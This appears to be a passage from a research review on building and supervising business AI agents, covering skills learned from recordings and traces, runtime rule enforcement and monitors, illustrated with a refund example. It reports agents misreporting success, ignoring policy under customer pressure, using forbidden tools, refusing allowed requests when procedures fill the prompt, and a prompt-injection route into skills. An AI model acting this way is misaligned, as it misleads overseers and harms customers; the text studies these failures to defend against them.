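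When video prompts replaced expert prompts, the unsafe rate stayed the same for the four agents that lost the most completions. Most of the additional failures were safe, because the agent stopped or ran out of time without changing anything it shouldn't have. But the company gets less work done for the same number of unsafe runs. Opus 4.6 had 22 valid successes and three unsafe runs with expert prompts, but only 14 valid successes and three unsafe runs with video prompts. Kimi K2.5's reports of success also became less reliable, with 8 of 20 wrong under expert prompts and 9 of 16 wrong under video prompts.

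In one unsafe run, an agent reported that it had added a patient and returned a plausible record, but the database contained the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. The validator detected the error because it had the correct number.

That knowledge came from the researchers, who had fixed each task's starting state, goal state, inputs, answer format and validators in advance, with help from experts. Gemini also received the inputs and an example of the expected answer. The recording supplied only the procedure, and Reintjes and colleagues warn against using it to decide what counts as correct. Likewise, at the refund company, a video of a clerk could replace some of the instructions for using the order program, but a manager would still have to write the clause that defines a finished refund.

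### Recordings compared with no instructions

*Work2Skill* (2026) reports better results for recordings, partly because it uses a different comparison. It tests agents given skills written from human demonstrations against the same agents without a skill.

Their recorder saves the screen video, the mouse and keyboard events and, where possible, the accessibility tree, which is the list of buttons and fields that a program provides for screen readers. With the tree, software can identify a click on a button called "Calendar" without inferring it from the picture. The researchers collected 350 demonstrations, about eight and a half hours in total. 64 cover personal and office tasks from a benchmark called MyPCBench, and 286 cover general computer tasks from OSWorld-Verified. They discarded recordings that left out important steps or ended in the wrong state, so every remaining demonstration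 was a success.

A language model then wrote the skills. It read the task and could look at whichever images, actions or stretches of video it needed, even after writing a draft. It was told to replace details of the demonstration with general descriptions, and to keep the rules, the order of dependent steps and the checks for completion. A program tested whether the finished skill had the right format and whether the model had reread it, but these tests don't show that the skill is correct.

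Each of the four models wrote its own skills and then used them. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit.

| Model | MyPCBench, no skill | MyPCBench, with skill | OSWorld, no skill | OSWorld, with skill |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.73 | 85.27 | 74.47 | 81.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.53 | 86.20 | 79.23 | 82.34 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.38 | 44.56 | 32.52 | 36.36 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.27 | 34.11 | 27.48 | 33.41 |

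The gains range from 4.67 to 10.54 points on MyPCBench and from 3.11 to 7.50 on OSWorld. Partial credit makes the agents look more dependable than they were. Even with skills, GPT-5.5 fully completed 48.4% of the MyPCBench tasks and Opus 4.8 completed 50.0%, though newer models now exist. Partial credit would mean little for a refund agent that checks the order but pays the wrong amount.

A recording alone wasn't enough. The researchers also applied two earlier methods, ShowUI-Aloha and Demo2Tutorial, to the same demonstrations, and in several tests agents with the resulting guidance scored lower than agents with none. One task was to book a restaurant for ten people after saving two favourites and looking at three alternatives. With guidance from either earlier method, GPT-5.5 made the booking but left some of the other steps unfinished. The new skill placed the final confirmation after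 those steps, and GPT-5.5 met all eight requirements.

In the main test, the agents repeated the tasks that people had demonstrated. To see whether the skills would still work when the details changed, the researchers altered the requirements of the 64 MyPCBench tasks, for example by giving a flight booking a new destination, date and seat preference. The original skills still raised the scores by 3.93 to 8.64 points. This suggests that a skill recorded with one refund could work for another customer and amount. This test didn't cover changes that require different steps, such as going from a 60-euro refund to one that needs approval.

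The researchers also removed parts of the recordings before GPT-5.5 wrote its skills:

- Without the still images, the MyPCBench score fell by 10.63 points, slightly more than the skills had added.
- Removing the keyboard logs caused the largest drop in fully completed tasks.
- A plain list of actions with the names of the buttons and fields worked better than the video alone.

The results also depended on which model wrote the skills. GPT-5.5 gained only 1.08 points from skills written by the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, while Qwen3.5-9B did slightly better with GPT-5.5's skills than with its own. If a company wants to run a cheap model, it may still be worth paying for a stronger one to write the instructions.

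The findings of *Work2Skill* and *LegacyWorld* are compatible because their baselines differ. Instructions from a recording can be better than no instructions and worse than an expert's. But neither study tested all three conditions, so their results can't be combined to estimate how much of an expert's advantage a recording recovers. The recordings also differed. In *LegacyWorld*, Gemini saw only video with highlighted clicks, and the tests with partial recordings suggest that keyboard logs and button names might have improved its prompts. *Work2Skill* doesn't separately report damage left by failed runs, so its higher scores don't show that the agents became safer.

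### Skills from many recordings

One way to try to make up for the gaps in a single recording is to combine many. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (Hao and Li, 2026) tries this with 2,000 synthetic recordings of office work. Its software cuts a recording wherever two consecutive actions are very different, such as typing and then a click. It then describes each segment by the average and spread of its actions, and groups similar segments into skills.

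Five of the eight groups each consisted almost entirely of one real skill, such as editing a document, but those five groups contained only 40% of the segments. Most of the rest were in two large groups that mixed different skills. The software also found too many boundaries, and only 42% of its cuts were at a real change of skill.

Hao and Li then tested whether the mined skills helped a model predict which skill comes next. Training Qwen3-8B on them raised its accuracy from 18.5% to 20.5%, but a baseline that always predicts the most common skill reached 34.9%. None of the eight language models they tried beat that baseline, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both of which now have successors. Predictions made from the generated SKILL.md files were also worse than the baseline. With all 2,000 recordings, the predicted sequences had an average edit distance of 0.528 from the correct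 ones, compared with 0.485 for the baseline.

Part of the problem is that averaging the actions in a segment removes their order, so copying before pasting looks much like pasting before copying. A refund approved before payment would likewise look much like one approved afterwards, a difference that matters a great deal to the company.

The test is limited because a program that always predicts the most common skill can't complete any task, while an agent might get some use out of an imperfect file. Still, the test shows why a company shouldn't judge generated skills by how sensible they look. *TraceCompiler*'s test with frequent pairs of tool calls gave a similar reason to be cautious about counting.

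### Learning from runs with unknown outcomes

Companies that already use agents can also use records of the agents' past runs. Like ordinary event logs, these records may not show which runs were correct. In *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to know which runs were correct. They used GPT-5.4, which now has successors, both to write the skills and to do the tasks.

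The model wrote skills from three kinds of evidence: successful runs only, a labelled mix of successful and failed runs, and the same mix without labels. The skills were written either as a workflow plan, which lists steps in order, or as an "ontology", which describes the things involved, their possible states and the rules for changing them, and leaves the order to the agent. The researchers tested the skills on tasks that hadn't supplied any of the evidence: 514 customer and employee support tasks from ThinkingBox-Bench and 480 banking, law and consulting tasks from APEX-Agents. Without skills, the agent passed 48.9% of its attempts at the support tasks and 26.6% at the professional ones. The table gives the change with skills, in percentage points.

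| Evidence | Support, workflow | Support, ontology | Professional, workflow | Professional, ontology |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Successful runs | +2.4 | −0.5 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| Mixed runs with labels | +3.8 | +2.9 | +0.4 | +1.5 |
| Mixed runs without labels | +1.0 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

Without labels, none of the improvements was clearly different from zero. Labels added an average of 3.1 points on the support tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 4.7. On the professional tasks, they added only 0.3 points, which could be chance. The instructions for writing the skills also changed slightly when the labels were missing, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

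Even the unlabelled runs had an advantage over most company records, because the researchers had used the outcomes to choose tasks that the agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed. When they instead picked tasks and runs at random and withheld the labels, the skills had no clear effect in any of the five support domains. Workflow plans raised the pass rate in management consulting by 4.5 points, and ontologies raised it in law by 2.5 points. But these are two of 16 results, and chance alone would produce about one that looked as clear.

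In one task, an employee reported a stolen phone without giving an employee number. The workflow plan from unlabelled runs included an instruction to stop if the number was missing, and all five attempts with that plan failed. All five attempts with the plan from labelled runs succeeded.

Labels didn't prevent bad rules, though. In a car insurance task, the labelled plan required a signed form before the company could add a certain driver. The rule came from a case in another US state, where it was correct. All five attempts with the labelled plan failed, while four of five succeeded with the unlabelled plan. A label applies to a whole run, so it doesn't show which steps were necessary or where they apply. Adding the state as a condition would have made the rule safe, much as the 100-euro limit does for refund approvals.

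In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial service from their company, Zep, that is stricter about evidence. It writes skills only from runs whose results have been confirmed by a tool, an authorised person or an outside system. An agent's own report of success isn't enough. Each claim in a skill links to the events that support it, so a reviewer can look up where a rule came from. Such links would have made it easier to trace the signed form to the other state.

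In Zep's tests, a strong model did a set of tasks, and three weaker models then did the same tasks with and without the resulting skills. The skills raised pass rates by 4.5 to 18.8 points. These gains are larger than those in Kang and colleagues' study, but most of them came from tasks the strong model had already solved. The main tests therefore show that skills help an agent repeat known work, but they don't show whether skills help with new work.

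Past runs also contain text from outsiders. A customer could write "refunds for this address never need approval" in an email, and a model might copy the sentence into a skill as if it were company policy. Chalef and colleagues treat such injected instructions as a security threat. A demonstration by a trusted clerk carries less of this risk if the clerk doesn't open a malicious message during the recording.

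An agent may fail to follow a good skill, just as it may with a complete specification. Kang and colleagues recorded whether the agent had opened its skill in each run. In four of the five support domains, it had read the workflow plan before every failure. Some plans contained mistakes, but in other cases the plan included the necessary steps and the agent didn't carry them out.

### Gaps in written procedures

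Many companies already have written procedures, and a model can turn these into skills without any recording. But the procedures are written for people who know the job. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (Nakayama, Sota and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from expense approval. The procedure applies to expenses under 250 dollars and excludes those over 250. It omits what to do with an expense of exactly 250 dollars and where an agent can find the manager's email address.

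Their system has a language model look for gaps by asking five things about a procedure:

- Is it clear when the procedure starts?
- Does it specify every input?
- Are the steps and decisions unambiguous?
- Does it define the result?
- Does it cover errors and unusual cases?

The model turns each gap into a question for a person. Clarifications, business rules and unusual cases in the answers become part of the written procedure, while technical details, such as which tool returns the manager's address, go into a separate file. If the company raises the limit to 300 dollars, it can revise the procedure and generate a new skill without explaining the technical details again.

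The researchers first tried this on three procedures, for expenses, hiring and copy editing. Adding the clarifications lengthened them from 21 to 72 lines, from 32 to 110 and from 44 to about 95. The original procedures had therefore left out much of what an agent needed to know, even without counting the technical details.

Nakayama and colleagues then regenerated skills from the revised procedures and the separate files, and compared them with versions a developer had corrected. In the three-workflow study, eight of nine regenerated skills counted as equivalent. A larger study of eight workflows gave a less certain result. With a simple prompt, a language model judged only 12% of the skills equivalent. It accepted 29% when given the separate technical knowledge, and 58% when also given a report on that knowledge. The result depends so much on what the judge receives that it is weak evidence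 of how well the skills would work. The researchers also used the same model for both judgments, and didn't measure whether agents completed more tasks.

The five questions are still useful without the rest of the system. A model could notice that the refund company's written approval rule doesn't cover split refunds or unanswered requests before anyone extracts a log or records a clerk. It would be less likely to ask about rejected bank transfers, which came up only because of the double payment in the log. The company should keep the refund manager's answers in the specification so they aren't lost when somebody regenerates the agent's instructions.

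## Checking an agent's actions while it works

Even with good instructions, the refund agent may try to pay 140 euros before a manager has approved the refund. A runtime check can hold that payment, but it has to work from an unfinished trace. If a step is missing, the agent may have skipped it or not reached it yet.

### Violated for good or only for now

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses four verdicts from research on runtime verification. A rule is satisfied for good if every possible continuation of the run satisfies it, and violated for good if every continuation violates it. Otherwise the verdict is provisional, and the rule is satisfied or violated for now, depending on whether the run would satisfy it if it ended at this point.

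These are the verdicts for a refund of 140 euros, if the amount stays the same:

| Trace, including the proposed action | Approval before payment | Notification after payment | At most one payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, C | Satisfied for now | Satisfied for now | Satisfied for now |
| R, C, P | Violated for good | Violated for now | Satisfied for now |
| R, C, A | Satisfied for good | Satisfied for now | Satisfied for now |
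| R, C, A, P | Satisfied for good | Violated for now | Satisfied for now |
| R, C, A, P, N | Satisfied for good | Satisfied for now | Satisfied for now |
| R, C, A, P, P | Satisfied for good | Violated for now | Violated for good |

Suppose the agent has received the request and checked the order, and now proposes to pay. Before the payment tool runs, the program adds P to the trace and evaluates the rules. Approval must come before payment, so a later approval couldn't fix the violation. The program blocks the payment and removes P from the trace, leaving R, C. The agent can still ask a manager for approval and then pay.

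The notification rule, by contrast, is violated right after every payment, because the customer hasn't been notified yet. Blocking every action that leaves a rule violated would therefore prevent all payments. The agent can still send the notification until the run ends, so the violation becomes final only then.

A program can also check the run when the agent tries to stop. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo's system, ContrAgent, then lists the obligations that are still open and prompts the agent to meet them. A program can also enforce a stricter rule, which requires the agent to notify the customer in its next action after the payment. If the agent did anything else next, no later action could repair the violation, so the program could block that action. But the refund agent would then have to tell the customer about the payment before checking whether the bank had accepted the transfer.

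Blocking the agent's actions doesn't help with the 14-day deadline in clause 12 of the refund specification, because the agent would miss it by doing nothing. The company needs a timer that alerts somebody.

Researchers call a rule a safety property if every violation can be detected from an unfinished trace. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo prove that checking such rules during the run gives the same result as checking them afterwards. The rules for the order check, the manager's approval and the single payment are safety properties. The rules for the notification and the required end state have to be checked at the end of the run.

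Checking rules one at a time can miss an action that makes it impossible to satisfy all of them. Suppose the company adds two rules: every approval leads to a later payment, and no payment follows a refusal. After R, C, A, the agent proposes to refuse the refund. If it did, it could still satisfy the first rule by paying or the second by not paying, but no continuation would satisfy both. A program that evaluates the rules together would block the refusal, which separate checks would allow.

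### Scoring a run that hasn't ended

Alignments have a similar problem with unfinished traces. A complete alignment compares the trace with a run that reaches the end of the model, so it counts every step still to come as missing. Raun and Awad (2022) point out in *I Will Survive* that this overestimates how far an unfinished case deviates from the model.

A prefix alignment compares the trace with only the beginning of a permitted run. As Schuster and Kolhof (2021) explain in *Scalable Online Conformance Checking Using Incremental Prefix-Alignment Computation*, the model's part of the alignment may stop in any state from which it can still reach a proper end. The table follows a flawless 140-euro refund through the refund net with the 100-euro guard, using the standard costs:

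| Trace so far | Fitness from a complete alignment | Cost of a prefix alignment |
|---|---:|---:|
| R | 0.400 | 0 |
| R, C | 0.667 | 0 |
| R, C, A | 0.714 | 0 |
| R, C, A, P | 0.875 | 0 |
| R, C, A, P, N | 1.000 | 0 |

The finished trace R, P, N, in which a clerk paid a small refund without a recorded check, had a fitness of 0.857. The flawless run scored lower than that until it made its payment. If the company stopped any run whose fitness was below 0.8, it would stop every run at the first step.

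If the agent proposes P after R, C, the cost of the prefix alignment rises from 0 to 1. Either an approval is missing before the payment or the payment shouldn't be there, and both explanations have the same cost. Raun and Awad describe a similar tie and leave it unresolved. The payment can't go ahead under either explanation, so the tie doesn't affect the decision to block it, but it does affect whether the message to the agent should be "ask a manager" or "don't pay".

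The cost of an optimal prefix alignment never falls as the trace grows. If it did, cutting off the longer trace's alignment at the earlier event would give the shorter trace an alignment with a lower cost than its optimal one, which is impossible. A rise in cost therefore means the agent has deviated in a way that later actions can't undo. A cost of 0 means the agent hasn't deviated so far, but the task may still be unfinished. If the agent stops after R, C, A, P, the cost is still 0 even though the customer never hears about the refund, so the company also needs a complete alignment at the end.

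Searching from scratch for an optimal alignment after every event would waste work. Schuster and Kolhof keep the earlier search and continue it when the next event arrives. If the event fits the current state of the model, their program adds a synchronous move without searching. Raun and Awad save time by comparing the trace with a finite sample of permitted runs, stored as a tree. In extreme cases this was roughly a thousand times faster than the leading method for prefix alignments, but the results are approximate.

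An approximate method can report a deviation where there is none. Such a false alarm wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but in a runtime check it would delay a customer's refund. The refund net is small, and a language model usually takes seconds to choose an action, so the company probably has time to compute exact results.

An agent sometimes takes over a case halfway through. If a clerk has already checked the order and the agent's trace starts with A, a prefix alignment will show two missing steps. The company could add the clerk's events to the trace or use the alignments for fragments that Schuster, Föcking and colleagues (2022) define in *Conformance Checking for Trace Fragments Using Infix and Postfix Alignments*.

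### Rules computed from a correct run

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses the same rules to score finished runs, block actions and train a model. Its rule language builds on temporal logic, as Declare does, but its statements are about tool calls with their arguments and results. It can also express rules about every value in a trace, such as "each file the agent reads is eventually written back". Developers can add their own yes-or-no tests.

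Some of the ready-made conditions can give the wrong result. Before(approve, pay) holds only if the agent has used both tools and the first approval came before the first payment. A run that correctly ends in a refusal would therefore fail, while one in which the agent gets approval for refund 17, pays it and then pays refund 18 without asking for approval would pass. The refund specification avoids both problems because its formula applies only to payments and requires an approval with the same refund number.

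Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is:

*score = 1 − total weight of the violated rules ÷ total weight of all rules*

AgentLTL gives rules about the overall order of calls a weight of 4, rules about the order of two calls a weight of 3, and rules about the number of calls a weight of 3. Suppose the refund company has one rule of each kind: the steps R, C, A, P, N occur in this order, approval comes before payment, and there is exactly one payment. A late approval breaks the first two rules and scores 0.3. A double payment breaks only the third and scores 0.7, since extra steps don't affect the order. As with alignments, the more expensive mistake gets the better score. An agent that has only received the request and checked the order scores 0 because it has satisfied no rules yet. During a run, AgentLTL therefore ignores the score and checks only for permanently violated rules.

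Elkoussy and Perez generated the rules for their benchmark automatically. They used twelve templates for procedures such as repeating a step until a total is reached, or choosing a tool based on an earlier result. For each task, a program carried out the procedure correctly, and the rules were derived from its trace. The rules covered which branch to take, the arguments, and the order and number of calls. The tools did integer arithmetic and had names like "tool_b", so a model couldn't guess the procedure from the names.

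Seven models tried the tasks in three settings, with 360 runs per model in each. In the baseline, the researchers scored the runs after they finished, without blocking any calls. With block-and-warn, the program blocked a violating call and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. With soft-block, the agent couldn't override a block, and the program ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The table gives the average compliance scores.

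| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models and raised the share of correct answers by 1.9 percentage points on average. It lowered compliance for the other two, which had the highest baseline scores. Elkoussy and Perez write that soft-block was the worst setting for four models, but by their scores it was the worst for only three. Ending a run prevents further violations but leaves the remaining steps undone, and those also count as violations in the score.

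Neither kind of blocking would suit the refund company's approval rule. Under block-and-warn, the agent could pay 140 euros without approval by insisting. Under soft-block, a few bad attempts would end the run and leave the customer waiting. The company would do better to block the unapproved payment every time and let the agent continue with other actions. If the agent keeps trying, the program can hand the case to a clerk.

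Rules computed from one correct run may also be too strict. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of its baseline runs but satisfied only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models often batch or skip calls that the procedure lists one after another. Skipping a required check is serious, but batching independent calls may be harmless. A single trace doesn't show which of its orderings matter, as *TraceCompiler* also found.

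The researchers then used the score to train Qwen3-4B, a small model. On 39 tasks from two templates excluded from training, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance rose by 17.5 points. These gains can't be attributed to the compliance score alone, because it made up only half of the reward. A quarter depended on the correct answer and another quarter on similarity to the correct trace. The trained model still failed every task that combined nested loops with branching.

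### Generating only permitted actions

A program can steer the model while it is writing a tool call, instead of blocking the finished call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called Agent-C. A developer writes rules about what must happen before or after a call, and the rules can refer to arguments, earlier results and data in the company's systems.

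One of their rules, which is close to clause 13 of the refund specification, lets a shop send a refund only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a PayPal refund. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions but attempted the refund anyway. Agent-C looked up how the customer had paid and blocked it.

The check works like this:

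1. The model writes a tool call, and Agent-C reads the tool's name and arguments.
2. Agent-C fetches the data that the rules need, such as the original payment method.
3. It adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula.
4. A solver looks for a continuation that satisfies all the rules together.
5. If there is one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another.

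With open models, Agent-C can go back to an earlier point in the text and have the model generate different words. Commercial providers don't give access to all the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again from the beginning. If the model can't produce a permitted call within a set number of attempts, Agent-C records an error. It also uses the solver to check whether the run may end, which would catch a missing notification.

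Because the solver checks all the rules together, it would detect the dead end with the approval and the refusal. But a continuation that is logically possible may be impossible in practice. For example, the solver can find a continuation in which a notification follows the payment, even if the mail server is down.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. They measured conformance, the share of runs that followed the policy, and utility, the share that followed the policy and completed the task.

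| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
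| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The researchers also wrote 34 tasks in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted in five of the 17 retail tasks and two of the 17 airline tasks. With Agent-C, none of the models did so in any of the tasks. All of these models now have successors, which may follow policies better without it.

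An agent that does nothing also conforms perfectly, so utility is more informative than conformance. Utility rose in every row of the table, but agents using Agent-C still completed fewer than half of the airline tasks. The check can stop an agent from cancelling the wrong flight, but it doesn't help the agent find a better flight.

The 100% figure measures conformance to the rules Agent-C received, which Kamath and colleagues wrote from the benchmark's policy documents. If the refund company forgot to include clause 9, Agent-C would let the agent split a large refund to avoid approval, and the run would still count as conformant.

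A rule is also only as reliable as the evidence it checks. Some τ-bench policies require the customer's explicit confirmation, so the researchers gave the agent a tool that records one. A call to this tool shows that the agent recorded a confirmation, but not that the customer gave it. At the refund company, the approval event should come from the manager's account in the approval program, and the agent should have no way to create it.

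### Rules in the prompt or in the program

A company could instead put the rules in the agent's instructions. ContrAgent's developers used SOPBench, a benchmark of customer service tasks with written operating procedures, to compare this approach with enforcement. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven areas, including banking, healthcare and hotels. The procedures allowed only some of the tasks.

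| Method | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges every call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

When the procedure was in the prompt, the agent refused many requests it should have granted, and the problem got worse as procedures grew longer. It completed only 18% of allowed tasks with ten or more constraints, while with ContrAgent the figure stayed at 77% or above. The refund specification has 18 clauses, so the company has reason to test whether its own model also refuses allowed requests.

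When ContrAgent blocked a call, it sent the agent a message identifying the rule responsible and, where possible, what to do instead. ContrAgent didn't add the procedure to the prompt. In healthcare, the agent sometimes stopped after receiving this message, although it could have tried again. SOPBench suits the method well because each task comes with an explicit graph of conditions. A vague policy such as "handle refunds sensibly" would be much harder to translate into rules.

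AgentLTL took its rules from traces of programs that followed a known procedure, and Agent-C took its rules from written policies, as ContrAgent did for SOPBench. These experiments are good evidence that software can enforce a rule once somebody has stated it precisely, but they don't test whether rules mined from a log of employees' work are good enough to enforce.

### Models learned from agents' own runs

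Other researchers mine traces of agents' work rather than people's. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) turn recorded runs into finite-state machines and use them to predict which runs will fail. Each state stands for the agent's last activity, so the machine is essentially a directly-follows graph. On twelve public datasets, the machines had between 7 and 43 states.

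The benchmarks set the standard of correct behaviour by labelling most of the runs as passed or failed. The machine has no such standard, because it learns from both kinds of run. It could replay nearly all new runs in full, whether they succeeded or not, so replay fitness predicted failure no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one.

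Other measurements worked much better. The researchers recorded how often a run visited each state, how many errors occurred there and how surprising each step was. From these, a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.94 on one set of customer service tasks and 0.80 on a set of programming tasks. The surprise of a step, in bits, is:

*surprise = −log₂(probability of this activity after the previous one)*

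The refund log shows why surprise can't replace a rule. After the order check, 66 of 97 cases go straight to payment and 21 go to a manager. Without the researchers' smoothing, payment has a surprise of 0.56 bits and approval 2.21 bits. For a 140-euro refund, a monitor that looked for surprising steps would therefore rate asking for approval as more suspicious than paying without it.

Cho and colleagues also tried to detect failing runs early. On the programming tasks, a simple monitor caught 95.5% of the failures and flagged runs after 32% of their length on average. Its F1 score was 0.904, but flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84.3% of the runs failed. These figures imply that the monitor also flagged about five in six of the successful runs, so stopping every flagged run would lose most of the successful ones. The monitor may still help decide which runs a person should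 look at first.

Testers can also use a learned model to decide where to probe an agent. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentEval, which tests an agent using only its chat window. AgentEval holds 12 to 16 conversations with the agent, and a language model labels each reply with an activity, such as "request confirmation". AgentEval builds a directly-follows graph from these labels, then writes tests that lead the conversation to a chosen point and do something unexpected there. For example, the simulated customer might withdraw a cancellation just when the agent asks for confirmation.

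The tester has no access to the company's policy. A language model writes the criteria for each test from the observed conversations, and the same model judges the result in a separate step. The researchers measured the quality of the tests with a separate auditor model that could read the agent's source code and policy. On four customer service agents, up to 50 tests per agent covered between 38.8 and 46.0 different boundaries on average. When AgentEval had only a summary of the graph and didn't aim its tests at particular points in the graph, the tests covered 2.0 to 7.0 fewer boundaries.

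The judgments were less reliable than the coverage. Over five repetitions, the judge and the auditor agreed that 81 runs of these tests revealed a fault. The researchers checked those runs by hand and confirmed 43. Some of the confirmed faults were serious. In one, an airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation.

AgentEval also writes ordinary tests that repeat successful conversations and treat the values the agent stated earlier as correct. An agent that always quoted the wrong price could therefore pass. Lin and colleagues suggest reusing the tests after each update, and the tests are well suited to detecting changes in an agent's behaviour. To check whether the refund agent respects the 100-euro limit, a tester would need the company's rule.

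In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) check agents' behaviour against the developer's written description of them. They ran a small calculator application 290 times on the same formula, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 ÷ 5, and used process mining to find the points where the runs diverged. A language model then searched the description for an instruction that explained a selected branching point. The branch counts as intended if the description contains such an instruction, and otherwise as an accident of the model's behaviour.

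The application's manager agent had instructions to delegate all calculations and never use the tools itself, but it used them in most runs. The developer hadn't explicitly given the manager an empty list of tools, and Fournier and colleagues recommend doing so. The refund company could similarly enforce clause 3, which bars the agent from approving refunds itself, by leaving the approval tool out of the agent's toolset.

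The company could also run its agent many times on the same test request for 140 euros and look for runs in which it pays before getting approval. The rarer this mistake is, the more runs the company needs. If the agent skips the approval with probability *p*, the chance of never seeing this in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the mistake happens in 1% of runs, the company needs 299 runs to bring this chance below 5%.

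## What event logs cannot specify

A runtime check can only enforce a rule that somebody has stated. Only four of the 18 clauses for the refund company's agent came from the company's log. A bigger log would have helped with some of the others, for example by including a bank transfer that bounced. But it wouldn't show what the agent is allowed to do, what refunds are for, or what would have happened if the clerks had acted differently. Once the agent starts work, part of the log also comes from the agent's own actions.

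### What staff did and what they may do

An event shows that a clerk paid a refund, but not that the clerk had permission, and still less that an agent may do the same. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* blurs the difference between practice and permission by presenting rule mining as a way "to elicit normative behavioral constraints". The mined rules summarise what people did, and readers of the resulting specifications were unsure when an agent had to wait for a person.

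The public log of Italian traffic fines is a good test because Italian law sets out how the police must handle these cases. According to *Time and Activity Sequence Prediction of Business Process Instances* (2016), a fine doubles if the driver doesn't pay within 60 days of the notification. An analyst could infer this rule from the log, since the example cases repeatedly show the penalty after 60 days. The deadline for appealing to a judge is harder to infer. The law allows 30 days, but Calegari and Amyot (2026), in *Goal-driven Variant Categorization*, measured filing times of 91 to 113 days. Whether the drivers filed late or the office was slow to record the appeals, an analyst who took the limit from the log would make it about three times too long. The penalty is more regular probably because the office's software adds it, whereas appeals depend on what people do.

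Security researchers have the same problem when they mine access policies from logs. These policies are rules about people's attributes, such as "members of the refund team may open orders". *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) lets a mined policy grant permissions that never appear in the log, since staff may not have used all of theirs yet, but how many to add is partly a guess. In *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019), policies mined from logs with only 7% of all possible requests correctly authorised at least 40% of future requests, and sometimes 80%. That is useful for a first draft, but the paper warns that such tools can't replace the people who administer access. A policy may also have to forbid some requests in the log because the system should have denied them. *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (2020) says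 earlier methods couldn't handle such requests.

The clerks paid 63 refunds of 100 euros or less without a manager. If managers see these payments every week and never object, they presumably accept them, and a defender of mining could treat that acceptance as permission. This inference is reasonable for the small refunds but weaker for the late approvals, because a manager may not have noticed that the money had already gone out.

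Even real permission may not carry over to an agent. In an example from De Giacomo and colleagues, an executive manager can approve or deny any internal travel expense. The researchers deliberately set no rule for this decision, because the organisation trusts the manager to use informal knowledge. A log of the manager's decisions would contain many approvals and no conditions. If an agent took over the role with the same freedom, the organisation would be relying on the agent's judgment when it had only had reason to trust the manager's.

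### Many purposes fit the same cases

The refund clerks might be trying to give customers what they are owed, avoid complaints or close cases quickly. These aims usually lead to the same steps, but they can conflict when a customer without a valid claim threatens to post a bad review. An agent that had inferred "avoid complaints" from the log would pay the refund in that case.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied methods that infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour or from people's preferences. A reward function expresses a goal by giving every step a number, which can depend on how the step turns out. The researchers proved that different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour, so no number of demonstrations can tell them apart.

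Suppose that 10% of the company's bank transfers bounce. The table compares a sensible goal with an absurd one.

| Goal | Value of a successful transfer | Value of a bounced transfer | Average if 10% bounce | Average if 50% bounce |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The customer gets the money | 10 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| The transfer bounces | 0 | 90 | 9 | 45 |

With the current bank, a payment is worth 9 on average under both goals, so two agents with these goals would behave identically. If the company adds a payment service that bounces half of all transfers, the second agent will prefer it. A person would dismiss the second goal immediately, but only because they already know what refunds are for.

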